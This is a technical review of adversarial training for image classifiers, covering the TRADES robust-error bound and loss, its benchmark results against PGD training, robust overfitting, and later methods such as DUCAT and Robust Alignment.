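Averaging over all inputs then gives a bound on the clean error. Let R_φ(f) be the classifier's average surrogate loss, and let an asterisk mark the lowest value that any classifier can achieve. The excess clean error is the average of |2η − 1| over the inputs where f chooses the less likely label, counting the others as zero. Each such choice adds at least ψ(|2η − 1|) to the loss. Because ψ is convex, applying it to an average gives no more than the average of its values. Therefore

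ψ(R_clean(f) − R*_clean) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ

For a calibrated loss, ψ has an inverse, so a small excess loss guarantees a small excess clean error.

### The upper bound on robust error

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem combines this result with the split of the robust error. Subtracting the lowest possible clean error from both sides of the split gives

R_rob(f) − R*_clean = [R_clean(f) − R*_clean] + R_bdy(f)

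By Bartlett's inequality, the term in brackets is at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ). The boundary error takes three more steps:

1. Drop the condition that the clean answer is right. This can only raise the share, because it adds misclassified inputs that lie near the boundary.
2. An input is near the boundary if some x′ makes f(x)·f(x′) zero or negative. Dividing this product by a positive number λ doesn't change its sign.
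3. Replace the count with a loss. If φ is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for every input that counts. All four losses in the table meet this condition.

Together, these steps give

R_rob(f) − R*_clean ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The first term on the right measures accuracy on clean inputs. The second, which does not involve the label, penalizes scores that change sign, or come close to it, under attack.

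Suppose a classifier gives every input a score of 2 with the correct sign, and the worst permitted change reduces the score to 0.5. With the hinge loss, the first term is zero. For λ = 1, the penalty is the hinge loss at 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is also zero, so the bound correctly guarantees that there are no robust errors. For λ = 2, the penalty is the hinge loss at 0.5, which is 0.5. The bound on robust error is then 50%, although the true figure is still zero. The theorem holds for every positive λ, but the choice of λ affects how tight the bound is.

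Zhang and colleagues compared the two sides of the bound on handwritten 1s and 3s from MNIST, with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. For four values of λ, the right side exceeded the left by only 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points, which they took as evidence that the bound is tight. But the robust error was 0.57% to 0.66%, so the bound was about twice as large. The network had also almost completely solved this task, so both sides were likely to be small.

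### What the matching lower bound means

By a second theorem, no smaller bound of the same kind can hold for every distribution and every classifier. For any excess error θ between 0 and 1, and any loss that shrinks to zero as its argument grows, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal. The bound may still be far too high on a particular dataset, as the MNIST figures show.

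The example that proves the theorem has two possible inputs, both more likely to be positive than negative, and a classifier that always answers "negative". Suppose both are positive with probability 0.7, and the score is −0.01 everywhere. The clean error is 0.7 and the lowest possible clean error is 0.3, so the excess is 0.4. The expected hinge loss is 0.7 × 1.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 1.004, which is 0.404 above the minimum of 0.6. The product f(x)·f(x′) is always 0.0001, so with λ = 0.0001 the penalty is the hinge loss at 1, which is zero. The bound is therefore 0.404, compared with the true value of 0.4.

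The classifier in this example gives the same answer everywhere, so it has no decision boundary, an attacker can't change its answer, and all its errors are clean errors. The construction is essentially the one Bartlett and colleagues had used for ordinary classification. It shows that the first term of the bound can't be improved in general, but gives no evidence that the penalty is a close estimate of the boundary error.

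### Why the theorem does not prove a trade-off

Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on error for every classifier, including one with no clean errors and no boundary errors. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that human vision is such a classifier for the usual image perturbation budgets. The theorem does not imply that reducing one type of error must increase the other, although the paper's title refers to a "theoretically principled trade-off" and the result is easy to misread as a proof that robustness must reduce accuracy.

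Zhang and colleagues also say the theorem formally justifies the existence of adversarial examples, which they attribute to the large share of data near the decision boundary. This explanation mostly restates the definition of boundary error and doesn't show why the boundaries of trained networks lie so close to the data.

Their evidence for a real conflict is the stripes example and a less prominent theorem on how small the near-boundary share can be. The theorem covers inputs whose coordinates are drawn independently from certain symmetric distributions with a single peak, such as the normal distribution. If a classifier gives each answer half the time, the share of inputs within a small distance ε of its boundary is at least a constant times ε. A flat boundary through the centre of a normal distribution gives the lowest share, about 2ε when the variance is 1/(2π) in each direction. These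 distributions have no empty gap where a boundary could go, unlike the image classes Yang and colleagues measured.

### Whether a low loss means a low robust error

If the right side of the bound is close to zero, the robust error must be low. When no available classifier can achieve that, a lower loss might not mean a lower robust error. For ordinary classification, calibration rules this out if the class of models is flexible enough, but adversarial losses are harder to analyse.

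Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reviews an example where the PGD training loss fails. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so every input is within ε of the centre. One classifier gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where its score is tiny and negative. The attacker can move any input from the positive class to the centre, and inputs from the negative class are already misclassified, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a robust error of only 50%. Yet for any convex calibrated loss, the first classifier's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as its scores shrink towards zero.

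The two-class TRADES objective avoids this particular failure. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the bad classifier has a clean loss of about 1 and a penalty of about 1. A classifier with a constant score of 1 has the same clean loss and no penalty.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues prove in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that minimizing the TRADES loss within a given class of models isn't guaranteed to minimize the robust error within that class. They say the same of the PGD loss with cross-entropy. That paper and *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) both report that alternative losses with this guarantee achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in their experiments.

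These failures may be rare in practice. Frank calls the known example atypical and proves bounds for the PGD type of loss under conditions on the data. Those bounds compare a classifier with the lowest achievable robust error, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare it with the lowest clean error. The difference matters when classes overlap. In the stripes example, the lowest clean error is zero, but no classifier can have a robust error below one half.

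### From the bound to the training loss

The theorem suggests minimizing its right side. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues propose

min over f of E[ φ(y·f(x)) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

This already departs from the theorem, because it omits ψ⁻¹. The omission changes nothing for the hinge and sigmoid losses, where ψ(θ) = θ, but it matters for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. With an excess logistic loss of 0.01, the excess clean error can be almost 12 percentage points, so the first term of the bound can be much larger than the loss that replaces it. Zhang and colleagues say they omit ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and tune λ to compensate.

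The second departure is the extension to more than two classes. The network now outputs a probability for each class, and the loss becomes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where L is cross-entropy. The theorem covers only two classes, and it has λ inside the loss function. Here 1/λ multiplies the penalty from outside, as a weight. Later papers often call this weight β.

Implementations usually measure the penalty with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the clean prediction. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical, but it can also be close to zero when the predicted class changes. For example, if an attack changes a prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is only 0.0008. In the two-class theorem, any change of class has a penalty of at least 1. The KL penalty therefore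 measures how far predictions move, but it is no longer an upper bound on the boundary error.

The third departure is that PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the computed penalty may be too low. Zhang and colleagues expect a more thorough search to improve the defence.

The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a network trained with this loss will be robust, and good experimental results with the loss can't confirm the theorem, though the loss may still be a good choice.

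### The algorithm

For each batch, TRADES does the following:

1. It adds a small amount of normally distributed noise to every image, with a standard deviation of 0.001.
2. It takes K steps of PGD to increase the divergence between the prediction on the original image and the prediction on the altered one, clipping each result to the budget.
3. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the original images plus 1/λ times the divergence.

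On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031. The noise in step 1 is typically about a quarter of one colour level.

The attack needs this noise because the two predictions are identical at the original image, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so an attack that started there would never move. After a slight shift, the gradient is small but usually not zero, which is enough because the step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. PGD training doesn't have this problem because its attack increases the loss on the correct label, and that loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the original image.

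The attack in PGD training changes the image to make the correct label less likely, while the attack in TRADES changes it to move the prediction, whatever the label is. If the network misclassifies the original image, the TRADES attack may push the prediction towards the correct class, and the penalty then discourages that movement. This corresponds to the step in the proof that counts misclassified inputs near the boundary along with correctly classified ones.

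The penalty doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes TRADES easy to extend to semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training data has labels.

Earlier methods also combined a clean loss with a second term. Kurakin's method added the loss on attacked images with their correct labels. Adversarial logit pairing penalized the squared or Euclidean distance between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, but used the label to choose the attack. TRADES uses one kind of divergence between these outputs both to choose the attack and to penalize the network.

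### What the loss rewards

Suppose an image belongs to the first of two classes. The network predicts (0.9, 0.1) on the original and (0.6, 0.4) under attack, and the weight 1/λ is 6. The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The KL divergence is

0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

The TRADES loss is therefore 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46. PGD training uses only the attacked prediction, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The relative size of the two losses means little because the weight is adjustable, so it is more useful to compare how each loss changes. The table gives the probability of the correct class in four cases.

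| Clean image | Attacked image | TRADES loss, weight 6 | PGD training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Making the attacked prediction more accurate, as in the second row, lowers both losses. In the third row, the attacked prediction is no better than in the first, and the network is only less confident about the clean image. The PGD loss doesn't change, but the TRADES loss falls by almost two thirds. TRADES thus rewards a network for giving similar predictions before and after an attack, even if it does so by being less confident about the clean image.

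In the last row, the network is confidently wrong both times. The penalty is zero, so only the clean loss pushes the network towards the correct answer. If the weight on the penalty is very large, the total loss is lowest when the network gives every image nearly the same prediction, which is stable but useless. The weight therefore has to be low enough for the clean loss to matter.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

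Zhang and colleagues tested ten weights on CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, and on MNIST digits with a small convolutional network. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 20 steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST. The table shows five of the ten weights.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
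| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

Raising the weight trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as intended. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 24.1. The trade-off became steadily less favourable as the weight grew. Going from 0.1 to 1 added 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while going from 1 to 5 added 6.0 and lost 5.3. The last increase, from 4 to 5, raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2.

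Zhang and colleagues write that these results verify their theory of the trade-off. The results show a trade-off for this loss with these networks and training sets, but they don't show that every method must face one, and on MNIST natural accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. The figures for small weights also need some caution, because *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) links small weights to runs in which PGD greatly overstates robustness.

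For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a much larger network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results alongside those of the other methods they tested under PGD-20 with a budget of 0.031.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
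| Clean loss plus loss on PGD examples (after Kurakin) | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Penalty on changes caused by random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 95.34% | 0% |

With a weight of 6, TRADES had 9.6 points more robust accuracy than Mądry's network and 2.4 points less clean accuracy. Its clean error was 15.1%, compared with 12.7% for Mądry's network, and its boundary error was 28.3%, compared with 40.3%. With a weight of 1, TRADES had slightly better clean and robust accuracy than Mądry's network, so its gains didn't come only from giving up clean accuracy for robustness.

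The noise-based method also penalizes the difference between two predictions, but it had almost no robustness, which suggests that the search for a harmful change is essential. The fourth row uses multi-step examples because Zhang and colleagues found that Kurakin's method gave no protection against PGD when it used one-step examples.

The measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. The weight-6 network kept 56.43% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps, hardly less than with 20. Under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack it kept 81.24%, close to its clean accuracy, so that attack was evidently too weak to be informative. Better attacks have since lowered the network's robust accuracy to 52.92%, according to a leaderboard that Zhang, Yu and colleagues publish with their code.

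On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, TRADES and PGD training performed almost equally. They reached 96.07% and 96.01% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, and both exceeded 99.3% on clean digits.

Zhang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, using the weight-1 TRADES network and their own copy of Mądry's network. On adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained network, TRADES had 87.60% accuracy and the copy had 84.39%. Their accuracies on clean images were 88.64% and 85.49%, so the attack lowered each by only about one point, and most of the difference between the networks was present without it. When each network was tested on examples computed on the other, TRADES had 70.14% accuracy and the copy had 66.00%.

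### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2018 (formerly NIPS) tested the method against attacks that its designers did not control. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. Some teams submitted classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet, and others submitted attacks. Attacks could use only a classifier's predicted label, not its probabilities or gradients, but unlike in the NIPS 2017 contest, they could query the classifier up to 1,000 times per image.

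For each image, the organisers recorded the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that any of the five best attacks needed to cause an error, with no fixed budget. A classifier's score was the median of these distances, so a higher score was better. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018), an image misclassified without any attack counted as a distance of zero. A classifier that misclassified more than half of the clean images would therefore have scored zero, however stable its answers were.

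The TRADES team took first place in the defence track, among 1,995 submissions. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up in what they call a mean distance, although the official score was a median. An attack based on examples from a TRADES network also won the track for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class.

The result is good evidence that the method scales beyond CIFAR-10 and resists attacks that adapt to a classifier's outputs. It is weaker evidence for the loss itself, because the entries could also differ in their networks, training data and other choices, and the competition did not separate these effects. After the competition ended, Brendel and colleagues tested the three best defences with four attacks that had full access to the gradients. The defences were still more robust than the organisers' baseline models, but by a much smaller margin than under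 the competition's rules.

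## TRADES under stronger attacks and equal tuning

In the original comparison, TRADES had 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20, 9.6 percentage points more than the 47.04% of Mądry's PGD-trained network. PGD-20 might have overstated the robustness of TRADES in particular, or PGD training might be able to produce a more robust network than Mądry's.

Croce and Hein found that under AutoAttack, the published TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 53.08% and Mądry's network had 44.04%. TRADES still led by 9.0 points, so the weak attack was not the main cause of its lead. Better settings for PGD adversarial training removed most of that lead.

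### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the network's test accuracy throughout training. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first drop, accuracy on test images attacked with PGD-10 reached 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Wei and colleagues later studied this decline, known as robust overfitting. With ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, even after the network fits all of its training images.

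They found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet experiment continued the training of a network that another group had released, and the network's accuracy fluctuated a lot near the end. The decline was smaller on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

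Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the decline in robust accuracy but did not prevent it, and the best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at their best and at the end of training, but it still declined between those two points.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the weights from the most robust point in training. Choosing that point using the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images to choose it. Without early stopping, other remedies did worse. Hiding a random patch of each training image gave 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training, blending pairs of images and their labels gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0%.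 Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

Early stopping alone brought PGD training level with TRADES. Under the PGD-20 attack Zhang and colleagues used, Rice's best PGD-trained network had 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under Rice's own, slightly stronger version of the attack, they had 56.8% and 55.0%. Rice's network had 28 layers and the published TRADES network had 34, so any advantage from size would have gone to TRADES, although Rice and colleagues describe the two networks as having the same design.

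The original comparison was uneven because TRADES stopped training near its most robust point, while Mądry's network trained to the end. The TRADES code lowers the learning rate after 75 passes through the training data and stops one pass later. When Rice's team ran TRADES to the end of Mądry's schedule, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to a final 49.4%.

### Weight decay and other settings

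Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that Rice's PGD-trained networks were more robust than Mądry's even without early stopping. They looked for the cause in training settings that papers seldom discuss. Across 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10, training lasted between 30 and 300 passes over the data, batches held between 32 and 256 images, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

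The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice's team used 0.0005. Their setups also differed in the attack's random start and in how batch normalisation worked during the attack. Together, such differences changed robust accuracy by about five points, and a poor choice of weight decay alone could lower it by more than seven. Lower weight decay made the network learn faster but also overfit more. A badly chosen setting can therefore lower robustness by nearly as much as TRADES had seemed to raise it.

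The published TRADES network, a WRN-34-10, has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training of the same architecture, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping, reached 86.07% and 52.19%. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 53.00%. TRADES also benefits from better settings. Pang and colleagues retrained it and reached 53.94% under AutoAttack, about one point above PGD training with label smoothing and about two points above PGD training without it.

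Their experiments also show that a PGD test can miss a loss of robustness. When they weakened the training attack by stopping it early, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%. Its accuracy under PGD-10 fell only slightly, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

More recent measurements cover other datasets. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with both methods under the same protocol, as baselines for their own method. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

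| Dataset | Network | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.51% / 27.71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.75% / 16.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 51.14% / 20.02% |

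On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD training and two to three points less clean accuracy. On the other datasets, the two methods' robust accuracies were within about half a point of each other, and neither was consistently higher. The one clear advantage of TRADES was higher clean accuracy with the larger network on Tiny-ImageNet. TRADES has an adjustable weight, which PGD training lacks, but these results give little reason to think that the TRADES loss makes networks much more robust.

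### Runs in which PGD overstates robustness

A low TRADES weight can make PGD accuracy a misleading measure of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had higher accuracy under PGD-10, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

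Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the second network's accuracy to 12.2% by itself, a clear sign of gradient masking. The study counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight 1/λ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
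|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability. The number of classes also seemed to affect stability. With a weight of 1 and batches of 256, one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with two in three on Tiny-ImageNet.

Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual in practice. When the learning rate dropped during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs with a weight of 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. But the runs with weights of 3 and 6 were stable.

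A second kind of evidence comes from checking whether the attack has finished its work. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the altered image x′ where PGD stops. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

This is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it kept its current slope. Suppose there are two pixels, ε is 0.1 and g is (2, −1). If PGD has moved the pixels by (0.1, −0.1), both have gone as far uphill as the budget allows, and FOSC is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If it has moved them by (−0.1, −0.1), the first pixel is at the wrong end of its range, and FOSC is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

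In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply during training, the gradients at successive PGD steps became less similar in direction, and plots of the loss around an image became jagged. PGD-10 accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the instability. In some passes, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as Kurakin's team had seen with one-step training.

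The study's explanation is that TRADES penalizes the difference between two predictions, and a network can reduce that difference by making the attack fail. Tramèr's group described a similar degenerate minimum, but here the training attack takes ten steps. The penalty's gradient spiked in the batches where the trouble began, while the clean loss's gradient stayed fairly steady, which supports this explanation.

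Some runs recovered on their own after a brief fall in clean training accuracy. The proposed fix tries to trigger the same recovery. After each pass, the algorithm computes FOSC on held-out images. If the value exceeds a threshold, it adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. It also never selects a network with a high FOSC as the final model. For the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the accuracy of stable runs.

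The correction restores normal TRADES performance but does not improve on it, and a larger weight or batch often avoids the problem. The study concludes that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline without such a correction. This is a fair warning about low weights on datasets with many classes, but it is too strong for the usual weight of 6, where one run in ten was unstable with small batches and none with larger ones.

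### Whether predictions should stay constant

A more basic objection to TRADES is that its penalty is zero only if the prediction is the same everywhere within the budget, and this may be too much to require. A later paper led by Pang, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), makes a similar argument about the usual robust error. Write p(x) for the true probabilities of the classes given an image x, f(x) for the model's prediction, and D for a measure of the difference between them. The usual definition of robust error penalizes

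max over x′ of D(p(x), f(x′))

which compares the prediction at the altered image with the truth at the original one. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 at x and 0.5 at a nearby x′. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an error, because 0.5 differs from 0.6. A model that wrongly predicts 0.6 at both points has none. The true probabilities are therefore not the best solution, and the paper considers this one of the essential reasons for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

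Its alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction with the truth at the same point:

max over x′ of D(p(x′), f(x′))

A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere now has zero error. This definition is logically sound, but its practical importance depends on how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. A change of 8/255 rarely makes a clear photograph of a cat less likely to show a cat, so the two definitions should differ mainly for ambiguous images. Nobody knows p(x′) for an altered photograph either, so a training method must approximate it.

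### Dummy classes

Wang and colleagues also believe that adversarial training is too strict in requiring a network to assign the same class to an image and its altered copy. They used PGD-10 to attack four networks trained with different methods on CIFAR-10. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none of them, and up to 40% of the adversarial examples always succeeded. They infer that the requirement is unreasonable, but the result could also mean that some images are hard for any network trained on this dataset.

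Their method, DUCAT, gives each class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. For a clean image of a cat, the training label puts 75% of the probability on "cat" and 25% on "dummy cat", while for an attacked image it puts all of it on "dummy cat". When the network is in use, either answer counts as "cat", so the network can treat clean and attacked images differently and still give the right answer for both.

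Adding DUCAT to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. Adding it to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 47.62% to 48.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.67% to 77.74%.

The large gain came from a flaw in the test. AutoAttack tries to make some output exceed the one for the correct class. If an attack produces scores of 3 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog", it has succeeded by that criterion, but the final answer is still "cat" because "dummy cat" counts as "cat". Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the weights but not which dummy belongs to which class. They argue that this pairing is not part of the model and that an attacker would have to infer it from queries. This is a weak assumption for a white-box test, because the defence depends on keeping a simple list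 secret.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that uses the pairing of each class with a dummy class. The attack lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is higher, and succeeds only when another class scores higher than both. It reduced the robust accuracy of a network trained with PGD and DUCAT from 58.61% to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in a version with 1,000 steps. A network trained with PGD but without dummy classes had 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so DUCAT had made the network less robust.

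The same was true of all six combinations of training method and dataset that Yu and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, for example, PGD training with DUCAT fell from 25.20% to 10.55%, compared with 25.02% for PGD training alone. They did not test TRADES with DUCAT, but that combination's reported gain of about half a point came from the same unsuitable test.

### Robust Perception and Robust Alignment

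Two later methods keep the ordinary classes, so this flaw does not affect their AutoAttack scores. Robust Perception, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, encourages a network's internal response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, as long as its final prediction stays correct.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, develop a similar idea. All five of them had also worked on DUCAT. Let h(x) be the network's internal response at some layer, and Δ the adversarial change to x. Their ideal is a response that changes in proportion to the perturbation:

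h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ·(h(x + Δ) − h(x)), for μ between 0 and 1

Half the perturbation should cause half the change in the response.

Their method has two parts. The first reduces the training perturbation for images close to the decision boundary. They define these as correctly classified images that a perturbation of about 0.8/255 can cause to be misclassified. In their experiments, varying the training perturbation for these images hardly affected the network's robustness but affected its clean accuracy. Reducing it for the other images made the network much less robust.

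The second part uses two versions of each image, made, for example, by cropping or mirroring it. The algorithm attacks both versions and blends the attacked images. It then penalizes the network if its prediction for the blend differs from its predictions for the two clean versions, blended in the same proportions. This encourages predictions to change gradually between the versions instead of staying constant.

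With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Robust Alignment had 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.72% for the best of four baselines. Scores varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so this small difference could be chance. The more useful gain over TRADES was in clean accuracy, which was 83.69% compared with 79.67%.

Wang and colleagues also built their method into the code of ReBAT, an earlier method against robust overfitting. ReBAT uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it as the final model. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18.

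| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50% / 49.89% | 57.26% / 25.83% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% / 50.72% | 56.13% / 27.60% |
| Robust Perception | 82.27% / 50.75% | 56.43% / 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment, with ReBAT | 82.76% / 51.65% | 56.92% / 28.08% |

Robust Perception was only 0.03 points more robust than ReBAT on either dataset. Robust Alignment added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and about half a point on CIFAR-100, with slightly better clean accuracy. The older scores come from original papers, other groups' papers and new runs, so differences of this size are uncertain.

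Another weakness of the ResNet-18 comparison is its low baseline for PGD training on CIFAR-10, 46.74% under AutoAttack. Six years earlier, Pang and colleagues had reached 48.51% with PGD training on the same type of network, at almost the same clean accuracy. Their result is also higher than Robust Alignment's 47.94%, although Robust Alignment had 1.2 points more clean accuracy.

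## How much accuracy robust image classifiers give up today

Papers on adversarial training usually compare robust networks with one another, which doesn't show how much clean accuracy these networks give up for robustness. *VanillaBench* computes the difference in clean accuracy between each of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and several ordinary classifiers.

### The choice of reference

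The accuracy gap depends heavily on which ordinary classifier the robust one is compared with. A user who doesn't care about attacks could choose the best ordinary model on record, but that model often differs from the robust one in architecture and training data too. An ordinary network of the same architecture is a better guide to the effect of adversarial training. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

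| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched architecture | Same, exact matches only | Gap to the best, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

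On every dataset, the ten most robust models give up less accuracy than the average robust model. They tend to be recent networks that are larger or were trained on more images, and each of these changes can raise both clean and robust accuracy.

The averages include some models that are weak evidence about the trade-off. According to RobustBench, four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Another, designed for provable robustness, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

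For the matched comparison, *VanillaBench* found a published accuracy for the exact architecture of only 90 models and used a related architecture for 94 others. This matching seems to have produced an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* uses that same figure for this architecture on CIFAR-10, while its CIFAR-100 reference for the similar WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. The 14.0-point gap for exact matches is therefore more credible than the 17.5-point gap, although it is based on ten models.

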